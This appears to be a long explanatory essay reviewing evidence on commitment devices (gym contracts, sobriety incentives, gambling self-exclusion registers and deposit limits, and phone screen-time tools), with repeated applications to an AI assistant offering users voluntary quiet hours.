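Consumer surplus here means the long-run benefit a participant gets from exercise, minus the effort it takes and any money they lose. In their 2020 draft, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the 8-visit contract ended up $7.91 worse off on average. The average loss was $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit one. In the published version, they also conclude that offering the contracts lowers consumer surplus.

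The extra exercise was worthwhile, because people had been skipping visits that would have been good for them. But many missed their target and lost the $80. The model also predicts that people put off visits early in the four weeks and then cram in too many at the end, some of which take more effort than they are worth.

The contracts produce a small gain for society as a whole if penalties are counted as money somebody else can use. A flat payment per visit, offered to everyone and set to raise average attendance by the same amount, produces a much larger gain. It rewards each visit equally, whereas a person under contract who has made three visits with a week to go has no financial reason to make a fourth. Similarly, if a user promises an assistant no more than eight late nights a month, the promise gives them no reason to avoid a tenth after they have had a ninth.

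(A payment per visit needs somebody to fund it. An employer or a health insurer might, but an assistant's provider is unlikely to pay its customers to log off.)

These estimates depend on a model in which people's choices are judged by the long-run standard. The model assumes that effort is immediate and unrelated from one day to the next, that a dollar is worth the same whether someone gains or loses it, and that errors in valuing the payments average out to zero. It also relies on people's forecasts, which the researchers did not reward for accuracy because a reward would itself have given people a reason to go. In one demanding test, the model accurately predicted how people would respond to the 12-visit condition, although the researchers had estimated it only from the payments per visit.

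The assumption that could matter most is that every visit brings the same benefit, about $9.66, which leaves out any habit that outlasts the four weeks. A visit that someone only just decides to skip is worth at most about $4.40 to them after subtracting the effort. At $4.40 each, five extra visits after the contract ended could make up for even the $18.69 loss.

### A contract that followed a reward

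Three of the same economists found some evidence of such lasting effects. In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a Fortune 500 company. For four weeks, the treatment group could earn $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week. Attendance doubled, and the researchers estimate that at least 70 percent of the increase was new exercise rather than a switch from another gym.

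When the payments stopped, the researchers offered a randomly chosen half of this group a contract. Those who signed put up their own money and pledged to keep using the gym for two more months. If they broke the pledge, the money went to charity.

| | Payments only | Payments, then the offer of a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the payments ended | A quarter of the increase remained in the first month, and little in the second | Half of the increase remained over two months |
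| In the long run | Modest effects at best | Effects still detectable a year later |

In the version published in 2015, Royer and colleagues could still detect the contract group's extra visits several years on.

As in the savings trials, these figures cover everyone who was offered a contract, and only 12 percent took one. If the signers alone raised the group's average attendance to 50 percent above the control group's, each must have added about four times the control group's average. That is possible if the average is low because many employees never use the gym. The offer may also have led some people who turned it down to go more often.

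Royer and colleagues also found that employees who already exercised regularly were about as likely to take a contract as the rest, even though they had no obvious need for one. They found some evidence that over-optimism increased demand for the contracts.

Royer and colleagues suggest that regular exercisers don't sign by mistake, because a contract can replace willpower and make going to the gym less of a struggle for someone who would have gone anyway. *Conquering the inner couch potato*, a laboratory study, reports a related result. Its participants could commit in advance to an option that took more effort or waiting but paid more. Their choices were more consistent with trying to raise their motivation than with guarding against weak willpower. If these explanations are right, some people gain from a commitment that doesn't change what they do, and neither counting gym visits nor estimating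 present bias would detect that gain.

The wider evidence on exercise contracts is mixed. *Interventions to increase physical activity* describes contracts in which people staked their own money and became more active for long periods, sometimes years, but notes that guaranteed rewards work too. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults* found two studies of adults with overweight or obesity in which contracts with exercise goals didn't increase activity over four to six months. A third reported better exercise adherence and fitness.

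### Paying to stay sober

Giving up money for a commitment is better evidence of wanting it than ticking a box. Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) describes a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. Most of them were willing to give up substantial payments for a financial incentive to stay sober.

People randomly assigned to receive the incentives drank less during the day, though not less overall, and their savings rose by 50 percent. Schilbach found no clear change in how much they worked or earned.

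This case is more favourable than the gym because the drivers gave something up, got a benefit that the incentive didn't directly reward, and had plenty of experience of the problem. Even here, the high demand and the higher savings are separate findings. Chance decided who received the incentives, so the gain in savings shows that they helped on average, but not that the drivers who wanted them most gained most. Carrera and colleagues note that Schilbach discusses confusion and social pressure as possible influences on the drivers' choices.

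Asking people what they would pay for a commitment also gives noisy answers. If no one can name a price below zero, people who undervalue the commitment can't offset those who overvalue it, so the average comes out too high.

### Reading the uptake of a limit

Suppose 40 percent of an assistant's users accept when a screen offers to block them after 11 p.m. The provider can't tell how many of them stay up too late, how many tend to accept whatever they are offered, and how many misjudged what the block would do. It could get a rough idea by offering a random sample of users a block on hours when they never use the assistant. If 25 percent of the sample accept, many of the original 40 percent probably accepted for reasons that have little to do with late nights.

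The three measures from the gym research would also adapt well to an assistant. Before offering the block, the assistant could ask users how many nights next week they would like to be on after eleven, and how many they expect to be. It could then count the actual nights from its logs. A user who wants one late night, expects two and has five could use help. A night-shift worker who wants, expects and has four late nights doesn't need the block, even if they switch it on.

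To find out whether the block helps users, the provider would have to offer it to a random selection of them, as in the savings trials. Counting only late-night sessions would favour the block, because it prevents them. Sleep, or work finished the next day, would be a better measure, as savings were for the rickshaw drivers.

As with purchases, the provider should also ask users about regret some weeks later, preferably in the middle of the day. It could ask whether they would set the same limit again, and whether the limit ever stopped them from doing something they still think they should have done.

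## Self-exclusion and deposit limits in gambling

Gamblers in the UK can bar themselves from every licensed online casino and bookmaker for up to five years by filling in one form. More than 600,000 people are on the register, Gamstop, and none of them can cancel before their chosen period ends. That makes it stricter than the savings accounts or the gym contracts, since a saver with a hospital bill could withdraw the money early and a gym member could give up $80 and stay at home. But Gamstop covers only licensed companies, so a determined person can gamble elsewhere.

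Deposit limits are milder than self-exclusion. They let people keep gambling but cap how much they can pay into an account in a day, week or month.

### One form for every licensed site

A person can register for free on Gamstop's website and choose to be excluded for six months, one year or five years. Registering gives gambling companies permission to block their existing accounts and refuse them new ones (SBC News, 2023). Online operators have had to connect to the register since March 31, 2020. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, suspended the licence of a fantasy football company that hadn't connected, according to Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion*.

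Gamstop doesn't lift exclusions early, and it made a film in which a user called Deb explains why. In Gamstop Group's review of 2024, she describes going bankrupt at 37, signing up for five years and then trying to get round the block. The exclusion held, and she renewed it as soon as it ended. Hers is a single case that Gamstop chose, but it shows the purpose of the rule, because she would probably have ended the exclusion early if she could.

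When the chosen period ends, exclusions continue for seven years unless the user asks to come off, Gamstop's chief executive says in Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* (2024). A six-month registration is therefore a hard commitment for six months, followed by a default of staying out. Someone who has lost interest in gambling doesn't need to do anything to remain excluded.

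In December 2024, Gamstop added a version of its five-year exclusion that renews automatically. Greo's *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction* says users get email reminders and can opt out of the renewal. If they do nothing, they are locked out for another five years, whereas under the ordinary version they could leave on request.

In the second half of 2025, 47 percent of people who registered with Gamstop chose a five-year exclusion, and in December more than half of those choosing five years also chose automatic renewal, according to Gamstop Group. By July 2026, 614,738 people were on the register, over half of them with a five-year exclusion (Gamstop, 2026). The share is higher across the whole register than among new registrants partly because people with short exclusions can leave sooner.

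In Laibson's model of commitment, people usually refuse to bind themselves because they value the freedom to wait for an easier day. In a survey of Gamstop's users, 55 percent said they registered to stop gambling online altogether (Gamstop, 2024). For them, no evening of gambling is worth keeping in the way that a midnight hour spent on a job application is. They lose little by giving up every evening of it, so the model is consistent with their wanting a five-year lock.

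The default of staying excluded may also keep people on the register. At the end of 2024, 88 percent of people who had ever registered with Gamstop were still excluded. For Australia's register, the figure was 61 percent in June 2026, less than three years after it opened, based on counts in ACMA's *BetStop*. But Australians can cancel early, so the default can't explain the whole difference.

Many people who leave Gamstop's self-exclusion register evidently decide they were better off on it and return. Gamstop (2025) counted 9,980 removals and 7,508 reinstatements in the second quarter of 2025, though these weren't necessarily the same people.

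### Who signs up, and when

People with gambling problems are much more likely to have self-excluded, whereas uptake of the gym contracts was almost unrelated to who needed one. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Nine percent had at some point used Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion register. Of these, 80 percent gave answers indicating moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with 21 percent of the others. After adjustment for age, sex, mental health treatment and the kinds of games people played, the odds of having self-excluded were still about eight times as high for people with such problems.

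One likely reason for the difference is that the gym researchers offered everyone a contract, so people could have signed just because they tend to accept offers. Gamblers usually have to go to the register's website to sign up, and by then they have often lost a lot of money. Like the rickshaw drivers who paid to stay sober, they know the problem from experience.

Some people on a register don't have a gambling problem. The Swedish Gambling Authority (2023) asked 5,835 people for their main reason just after they had excluded themselves. Sixty percent said they had trouble limiting their gambling, 14 percent wanted to stop gambling adverts, and 6 percent had a relative or friend with a problem. Hannah, another user in Gamstop's review, registered so that her partner couldn't gamble with her details. In a separate Swedish questionnaire, about 30 people wrote in their own reason, most commonly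 that they had excluded themselves by mistake.

A mistaken choice does more harm when a scheme has no early exit. Sweden limits that harm by offering shorter periods. According to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, people can choose one, three or six months, or an unlimited period that they can end after twelve months. About two-thirds of those on the register in September 2022 had chosen the unlimited period.

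Young people tend to choose shorter exclusion periods. In the first half of 2026, under-25s made up nearly one in three of Gamstop's new registrations, and 38 percent of them chose six months. Gamstop takes this as a sign that they are using exclusion to control their gambling before it becomes serious. It might also mean that they are less sure they want to stop, or that five years seems longer to them than to older people.

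The decision to self-exclude can be quick. The Swedish Gambling Authority asked 5,503 people how long they had considered it, and 41 percent said a day or less, while about a fifth said more than six months. In Britain, registrations fell while England were playing in the 2026 World Cup and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. People seem to register once the excitement has passed or the losses are clear. If they had to wait a day before an exclusion began, some would change their minds at the next match.

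Naive gamblers won't register to exclude themselves, so some systems let somebody else start an exclusion. The 2024 review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* gives a worried relative and the gambling company itself as examples. Germany's national register allows exclusions of this kind. Like the quiet hours a parent sets, these exclusions aren't commitments made by the person they restrict, but they can reach people who would never ask to be excluded.

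### What Gamstop's users report

The most detailed evaluation of Gamstop is by the research company Ipsos. Between April and June 2024, it sent a survey to 175,000 users, received 4,651 answers and interviewed 40 people at length. Of those who answered, 75 percent no longer gambled online and 48 percent no longer gambled at all. Gamstop says an earlier evaluation found that 82 percent had stopped or reduced their gambling.

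Even so, more than a quarter of the people in the Ipsos survey said that gambling was still seriously harming their finances or mental health. Debts can remain after people stop gambling, but people who still gambled online were more likely to report such harm than people who had quit.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many people stopped because of Gamstop. Gamstop commissioned the study, the answers are self-reported, and there was no control group. People often register at a low point, and some would have cut down anyway. If, for example, 40 of every 100 registrants would have stopped gambling online without the register, then it accounts for 35 of the 75 who stopped.

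Also, only 2.7 percent of the people who received the survey answered it. Eight percent of them said they had used unlicensed or illegal gambling sites since registering. The true figure for all users may be higher, because a person who has gone back to gambling on an illegal site has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about how well their exclusion is working. If the figure among everybody else were 20 percent, the figure for all users would be very close to 20 percent.

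If 75 percent no longer gambled online, up to 25 percent still did, but only 8 percent reported using unlicensed sites. The others, up to 17 percent, may have ended their exclusion, played on a licensed site under another person's name, or not known that the site they used was unlicensed.

Users who chose a five-year exclusion were more likely to have stopped gambling altogether than those who chose a shorter one. The longer exclusion may have helped, or people already determined to quit may have picked it. Assigning the length at random could separate these explanations, but it would be hard to justify refusing a long exclusion to someone who asks for one.

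The 2024 review describes a randomized trial of a much shorter exclusion, in which Caillon and colleagues tested a seven-day block that at-risk online gamblers couldn't shorten. The block had no short-term effect on how much time or money they spent gambling. A gambler can simply wait out seven days, so the result is weak evidence about five-year exclusions, but it does suggest that a brief pause isn't enough by itself.

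### Why estimates of circumvention differ

Independent studies, most of them Swedish, find much more gambling during self-exclusion than Gamstop does. The Swedish scheme, Spelpaus, is at least as strict as Gamstop. It covers licensed betting shops and casinos as well as websites, licensed sites check it at every login, and nobody can cancel an exclusion that has begun. Yet *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) found that 38 percent of self-excluded online gamblers had gambled anyway, and Håkansson and Komzia found 49 percent two years later. In *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022), which studied a clinic for gambling disorder, the figure was 41 of 60 patients.

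| Survey or study | Who it covers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in Gamstop Group's review | 4,651 Gamstop users | Use of unlicensed or illegal sites | 8% |
| Earlier Gamstop survey, in Focus Gaming News | 1,703 Gamstop users | Use of unlicensed sites | About 12% |
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | Swedes who gambled online at least ten times in a year and had self-excluded | Any gambling while excluded | 38% |
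| Håkansson and Komzia | Swedes who gambled at least once in a year and had self-excluded | Any gambling while excluded | 49% |
| Swedish Gambling Authority | 607 people who were or had been on the register | Any gambling while excluded | 41% |
| The same survey | The same people | Gambling that was probably on unlicensed sites | About 37% |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | 60 self-excluded patients in treatment | Any gambling while excluded | 68% |

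Part of the difference comes from what the studies count. Someone on the Swedish register who buys a lottery ticket at the grocery store has gambled while excluded, but hasn't bypassed the register, because it doesn't cover such tickets. People named lotteries in 43 percent of the answers about what they had played, and in 24 percent they named the small casino tables in some restaurants, which the register also doesn't cover. But they named online casino games in 82 percent, so most of these people had gambled in a way the register was meant to prevent.

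How researchers recruit people matters more. Håkansson and Komzia surveyed only people who had gambled in the past year, which leaves out those for whom self-exclusion worked best. Suppose 100 people exclude themselves and 50 of them never gamble again. Of the other 50, 25 gamble during the exclusion and 25 wait until it ends. A later survey of current gamblers would miss the first 50 and find that 50 percent broke their exclusion, when the true figure is 25 percent.

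The clinic's figure has an even stronger bias in this direction, since people whose exclusion had solved the problem had less reason to seek treatment. The Swedish Gambling Authority distributed its questionnaire partly through a gambling helpline and support organisations, so it too probably reached people who were still struggling. Gamstop surveyed its own users, who may not want to admit a relapse to the organisation that excluded them. The true rate of circumvention is probably above 8 percent in Britain and below 49 percent in Sweden, but these studies don't show by how much.

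The increase from 38 percent in the earlier Swedish survey to 49 percent in the later one may not be a real rise. The earlier survey required at least ten occasions of online gambling in a year, while the later one required only one occasion of any kind of gambling. The figures are also based on only about 70 and 133 people, so the 11-point difference could be due to chance.

A British survey by Deal Me Out found that 67 of 100 people with experience of both gambling addiction and the black market had used illegal sites to get round Gamstop. Gamstop replied that its own figure of 8 percent came from a much larger sample. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of black-market users and the second is a share of Gamstop's users. If 8 percent of Gamstop's users gamble illegally, they could easily make up two-thirds of the black market's addicted customers.

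### Who relapses

The register works least well for the people with the most serious problems. Among the self-excluded Swedes in Håkansson and Komzia's survey, 89 percent of those who had gambled anyway showed signs of moderate-risk or problem gambling, compared with 69 percent of those who hadn't. Those who had gambled were also more likely to play poker and to report poor mental health, but age made no clear difference. In the Swedish Gambling Authority's survey, 53 percent of people who had excluded themselves because of a gambling problem or at a loved one's request had gambled during the exclusion, compared with 41 percent of all respondents.

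Some people relapse as soon as their exclusion ends. One Swede wrote of gambling away 1.4 million (presumably kronor, or well over $100,000) on the day it expired. A register that keeps people excluded until they ask to leave would at least have required this person to make that request first.

All these surveys record relapse only as yes or no. A woman who buys into one poker game in a year counts the same as a man who moves all his betting to a foreign site on the first night. In Gamstop's earlier survey, most respondents who still gambled said they gambled less than before, but the man in this example could be gambling more. To measure the difference, researchers would need records from banks or from unlicensed gambling companies, and the companies are unlikely to cooperate.

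Older schemes at casinos and betting venues had similar problems. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite a review in which 8 to 55 percent of people broke a casino exclusion at the casino itself, and 12 to 75 percent gambled elsewhere. But venues have one advantage over websites, which is that staff can catch people in person. In a study of a multi-venue scheme in the 2024 review, about a third of people broke their exclusion, and those who kept to it did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of getting caught.

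### Routes round the block and what closes them

Most people who get round a national self-exclusion register gamble with a company outside it. Of the 41 patients in the Swedish clinic who gambled while excluded, 28 used unlicensed websites. Nine used another person's identity or went to an illegal venue, and the records don't show what the others did. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* reports that some unlicensed companies advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". Gamstop's name therefore helps them find customers who have just tried to quit.

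In its earlier survey, Gamstop chose not to ask users about ways round the block, because they could have learned some from the question. That was sensible, but it meant the survey couldn't measure how common those methods are.

Wider coverage closes some of the gaps. Gamstop covers online gambling, so a person who registers with it can still bet in a shop unless they also join a separate scheme for betting shops, run by the same group. By the middle of 2025, fewer than 10,000 people had ever registered with the shop scheme, compared with more than 580,000 with Gamstop. Sweden covers both with one registration. But no national register can include companies that ignore the country's laws, and *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* lists the absence of foreign operators among the reasons that many schemes are easy to circumvent.

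Most UK banks offer a free block on card payments to gambling businesses, which customers can switch on in the bank's app. The bank recognises these businesses by a code that identifies the merchant's type of business. After a customer switches the block off, most banks wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing gambling payments again.

A card block works on foreign gambling sites as well as British ones, provided the site has the right merchant code. Payments to a casino that uses a clothes shop's code will go through. The customer also has to set the block on every card, and on a joint account each cardholder must set their own. Cryptocurrency payments avoid the block because they don't use the card. In the Swedish survey, people who had excluded themselves asked for their register to cooperate with banks, which would replace these separate blocks with a single one.

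Blocking software works only on the phones and computers where a person has installed it. Gamban, the best-known British program, blocks gambling sites around the world for between six months and five years, but the person can get past it by using another device, such as an old tablet.

Each tool therefore has a different gap, and a person who uses several must get around all of them to gamble. In the midnight example, an extra burden of 1 was enough to make the user hesitate. Finding an unlicensed site, a card without a block and an unprotected device may add that much burden, even if no single step is difficult.

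TalkBanStop (2026), an evaluation of a partnership between Gamstop, Gamban and the charity that runs Britain's gambling helpline, found that 68 percent of participants thought using more than one of the tools made it much easier to cut down on gambling. The partners recruited the 55 participants for a one-hour online session, largely from users of the blocking software, so people who had tried the combination and given up would mostly have been missing.

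Licensed gambling companies all checked the same self-exclusion list only once a law required it, and many people still found a company that didn't check it. AI assistants have no shared register, so a user can switch to a rival assistant when quiet hours begin.

### Deposit limits that loosen slowly

A deposit limit suits people who want to gamble less without quitting. How well it works depends on how quickly they can raise it. If a gambler can raise the limit from £50 to £500 in the middle of a losing streak, it is little more than a reminder of what they had intended.

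Delayed loosening, which lets gamblers lower their limit at once but makes them wait to raise it, solves much of this problem. Suppose someone sets a £50 weekly limit on Monday and has used it up by eleven on Saturday night. If they could raise it immediately, they might well pay in another £50. If they have to wait until Sunday, the excitement is delayed too, as the pleasure of the sneakers was, and the extra £50 no longer looks worth it.

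The delay costs very little when the increase is part of a plan. If the gambler decides on Wednesday to spend an extra £50 on Saturday's big race, they can raise the limit on Wednesday and have the money available in time. The wait stops only increases that can't wait, and in gambling those are rarely a good idea. (They can be with an assistant, as the job application showed.)

There is no similar reason to delay a reduction in a deposit limit. Present-biased people tend to want too much freedom in the moment, so when they ask for less, they are probably acting on their long-term plans. If they have to wait until the next day, they may change their minds.

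In Britain, the Gambling Commission's technical standards set a 24-hour wait before a customer can raise a deposit limit. After that, the customer must confirm that they still want the higher limit. A gambler who forgets to confirm therefore keeps the lower limit, whereas a customer who forgot to cancel one of Amazon's automatic purchases had bought the item.

A drawback of a 24-hour wait, and of the banks' 48- and 72-hour waits, is that it ends at the same time of day as it began. Someone who asks at eleven on Saturday night can confirm at eleven on Sunday night, when they may be tired and tempted again. A 36-hour wait would end on Monday morning. How long the customer has to confirm also matters. If the request stayed open for a month, a gambler could ask once and then raise the limit with one click on any bad evening that month.

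Since October 31, 2025, the Commission has also required operators to prompt new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, and to remind customers every six months to review their account. Since June 30, 2026, "deposit limit" has meant a cap on the total a customer pays in over a set period. Some companies had previously subtracted withdrawals from that total, so a customer with a £100 limit who paid in £100 and then withdrew £80 in winnings could pay in another £80.

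### Whether prompts and suggested amounts help

Prompting gets many more people to set a deposit limit, but may not make them lose less. In a randomized trial published in 2019, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring divided 4,328 Finnish customers of an online gambling company into four groups. One group got a prompt to set a limit at registration, one just before their first deposit, one just after it, and the fourth got no prompt. About 45 percent of the prompted customers set a limit, compared with 6.5 percent of the others. Over 90 days, the groups lost about the same amount.

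The simplest explanation is that many people set limits they would never have reached. A customer who usually pays in £40 a month can respond to the prompt by picking a limit of £200 and carry on gambling as before. The trial might also have missed a benefit for a small number of heavy gamblers, because their results vary widely and make up only part of a group's average. But the trial gives little reason to expect Britain's new prompts to reduce losses much by themselves.

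Customers can be led to set lower deposit limits by changing the amounts an operator suggests. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the British government, tested this with an online operator whose menu of limits included very large sums. Customers who saw a menu of lower amounts, or an empty box to type their own, set limits roughly 45 percent lower. The high numbers on the original menu had apparently made high limits seem normal. A lower limit is more likely to stop somebody, but the 45 percent figure describes the limits customers chose, not how much they went on to spend.

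An assistant that suggests daily time limits would have the same influence. If its options ran from one hour to twelve, four hours would look moderate.

### Compulsory limits and the company next door

Deposit limits usually apply to one company at a time, so a gambler with accounts at five companies and a limit of £100 at each can deposit £500. AP2's budgets for shopping agents have the same weakness. Håkansson and Åkesson cite a study of a Swedish measure that shut gamblers out of a company's site once they had lost a maximum amount there. In that study, people with moderate or serious gambling problems commonly moved to another company. Some of the self-excluded Swedes in the Gambling Authority's survey asked for a single limit covering all gambling.

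Norway comes closer to this because the state-owned company Norsk Tipping has a monopoly on legal online casino games. Its customers must set a monthly loss limit before they play, so naive gamblers have one too. Since 2016, the highest limit they can set has been 20,000 kroner (roughly $2,000) across all the company's games.

The national figures don't show a clear effect from the ceiling. In surveys by the University of Bergen, the share of Norwegians with a gambling problem was 0.9 percent in 2015, 1.4 percent in 2019 and 0.6 percent in 2022. The rate rose after the ceiling came in and fell only later, by which time Norway was also restricting foreign companies' advertising and payments, and the pandemic had disrupted people's habits.

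A ceiling of 20,000 kroner is also far more than most people would ever lose in a month. It can restrain only the heaviest gamblers, who have the strongest reason to continue on a foreign site once they reach it. Everyone else has to rely on the lower limit they choose themselves, which again raises the problem of people choosing amounts too high to stop them.

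## Screen-time limits and delays before opening an app

Limits on phone apps are the most similar feature to a chatbot's quiet hours that researchers have measured. The user sets a limit in a calm moment, and it takes effect when they are on the phone they wanted to use less. They also have a better excuse than a gambler for bypassing the limit, because the app that takes up their evening may contain a message they need to answer.

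The best evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

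### Limits that took effect the next day

A random 60 percent of participants could also use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for any app. They could change a limit whenever they liked, but the change took effect only the next day. Someone who had used up their 30 minutes of Instagram couldn't get more time that evening by raising the limit to 60. Stricter limits were also delayed, whereas under delayed loosening they would apply immediately. A person who decided at breakfast to cut down on Facebook therefore had one more day without the new limit.

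Phone Dashboard warned users five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then closed the app when they reached it. Users were again randomly assigned to one of five groups. In one group, they could "snooze" the limit and immediately get as many extra minutes as they asked for. In three others, the extra time began only after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on the group. The fifth group couldn't snooze at all. Anyone could opt out of the limits permanently, and about 4 percent did.

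Participants didn't have to set limits, and the researchers didn't pay them to, but about 89 percent set limits that would have restricted their earlier use. In the final three weeks, 78 percent still had such limits. Over 12 weeks, having the feature reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. The reduction was still 19 minutes a day in the last week, six weeks after the last survey.

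Uptake was far above the 28 percent for the SEED savings account, partly because the surveys asked people what limits they would like and then encouraged them to set those limits on the spot. Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), says that phones already have similar tools but few people use them, partly because they are hidden in settings menus.

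The gym experiment raises the question of whether people who set limits really wanted them. Allcott and colleagues argue that they did, because people kept their limits for weeks and those with tighter limits also reported more trouble controlling their phone use. Both points are good evidence that people weren't simply confused, though keeping a limit is weaker evidence when it can be snoozed immediately.

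On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits feature for three weeks. This average may be too high because the lowest value they could state was around minus $1. The gym section explains how such a floor can raise the average.

### Where the 22 minutes went

Use fell by 22 minutes a day from its earlier level. It would have fallen by about 53 minutes if everyone had obeyed their limits, and it fell less mainly because people snoozed them.

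Participants with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, where they were less likely to have set a limit. They also reported using the six services about 4 minutes more on laptops and other devices, though that estimate is less certain. If these figures are right, only about 6 of the 22 minutes were time away from a screen.

In a second part of the experiment, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and the researchers found no clear increase in the use of other phone apps. They don't know why the payments and the limits had different effects. Perhaps a limit interrupts someone who is already on the phone and looking for something to do, while a payment gives them a reason to plan something else for the evening.

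The switching matters more than the fall in use for the midnight user, because watching videos until half past twelve would leave them just as tired. In the experiment, though, people with limits reported losing less sleep to their phones and finding them easier to put down. Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

### How 22 minutes became a third of all use

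Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of the time people spend on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than double the effect of the limits, and the difference comes from habit.

The payments provide the evidence that app use is habit-forming. After they stopped, the people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the next three. Using an app less now therefore makes a person want it less later, and using it more should make them want it more. If temptation adds 22 minutes to today's use, the extra use makes the person want the app more tomorrow, when temptation adds to their use again. In the researchers' model, this process levels off at 48 extra minutes a day.

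The model represents temptation by adding a fixed amount, γ (gamma), to the value of each minute at the moment of use, while the beta-delta model shrinks the value of the future by β. Their predictions are similar. The 31 percent estimate depends on some strong assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, and on a sample of volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. It's also an average over very different people. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

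The habit result suggests that keeping to quiet hours for a few weeks could make the next few easier. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect, but those who knew payments were coming in three weeks hardly cut down in advance to make them easier to earn. Participants also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had been using the apps.

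### A pause before the app opens

The experiment also tested how long a delay has to be, but the 2022 paper combines the five snooze groups rather than comparing them. Allcott and colleagues were still working on that comparison in June 2026 and call the right amount of friction an open question. If temptation fades within minutes, a two-minute wait might help almost as much as a twenty-minute one, and it would be much less of a nuisance to someone with a good reason to continue.

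A study of one sec, an app by the developer Frederik Riedel, suggests that an even shorter wait can have a large effect on how often people open an app. Users choose the apps they want to open less often. When they tap one of these apps, one sec shows a screen with a brief wait, a message to think about, and the option not to open the app. TIME describes the wait as a breathing exercise.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users decided not to open the app in 36 percent of attempts. The number of attempts also fell over time and was 37 percent lower by the end than in the first week. Together, the two effects reduced actual openings by 57 percent.

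The researchers then tested the three parts of the screen separately in an online experiment, in which 500 people could watch short videos from social media. The option to turn back had the strongest effect. The wait also reduced the number of videos people watched, but the message didn't help.

One likely explanation is that people often open an app without much reason. In the midnight example's terms, opening it might be worth only +0.2, so almost any interruption is enough to stop them, especially if it includes a button for stopping. An interruption is less likely to stop a user who badly wants another hour with an assistant. The button for stopping was the part that worked best, but ChatGPT's break reminder leaves it out, and neither of its two buttons is labeled as a way to stop.

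The 57 percent isn't comparable with the 16 percent from Phone Dashboard, because it measures app openings rather than minutes of use. Many of the openings that people gave up may have been glances of a few seconds. Users reported spending less time on the apps afterwards, but they had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and some would have cut down without it. They could also have used the same services on a computer, since Riedel released the browser version only after the study.

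### Too easy to ignore, too strict to keep

Designers of these tools have trouble deciding how strict to make them. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) compares two common products. Apple's Screen Time shows a message when time is up, with an "Ignore Limit" button that many people press. The computer program Freedom can block a website with no way to override it, which helps people reach their goal but often frustrates them until they stop using the program. Earlier research cited in the paper found that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but they do little for people who have uninstalled them.

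Strict blocks cause trouble mainly because one app can serve several purposes. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had tried tools for controlling or tracking their screen time, and seven were dissatisfied. One participant needed YouTube to study English, but the blocker had no exception for studying, so they had to turn it off. They then got distracted and wasted more time.

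People can also gradually weaken a tool without giving it up. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein studied this with HabitLab, a program that tries different ways of discouraging its users from wasting time online, some much tougher than others. According to Lukoff and colleagues, HabitLab users tended to start with difficult settings and move to easier ones, but always expected to go back to the difficult ones.

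Present-biased people put off choosing a strict setting, as they do other chores. If an assistant asked them every evening how strict to be, they would probably keep putting it off. The assistant could instead let them relax the setting for one night and then restore the strict one the next day.

In a 2018 paper, Kovacs and colleagues also found that changing the method from time to time made HabitLab more effective but led more people to stop using it. Variety slowed habituation to security warnings too, but people can't remove a browser's warnings as easily as an extension they installed themselves.

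### Restricting part of an app

Lukoff and colleagues tried removing the distracting parts of YouTube instead of blocking it. They first surveyed 606 American users about what they wanted to change. Of the goals people named, 37 percent were about spending less time on YouTube, while 51 percent were about watching more of one kind of video or less of another, goals that a time limit doesn't help with.

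The researchers then built SwitchTube, an app for watching YouTube videos, and 46 people who wanted to change their habits used three versions for a week each. The Explore version opened with an endless list of popular videos and started the next one automatically. The Focus version opened with a search box and hid recommendations unless people turned them on. The Switch version let people switch between the two at any time. The table shows median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, given just after using the app.

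| Version | Feeling in control | Fit with personal goals | Satisfaction | Median time in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 117 minutes |
| Focus | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 145 minutes |
| Switch | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 107 minutes |

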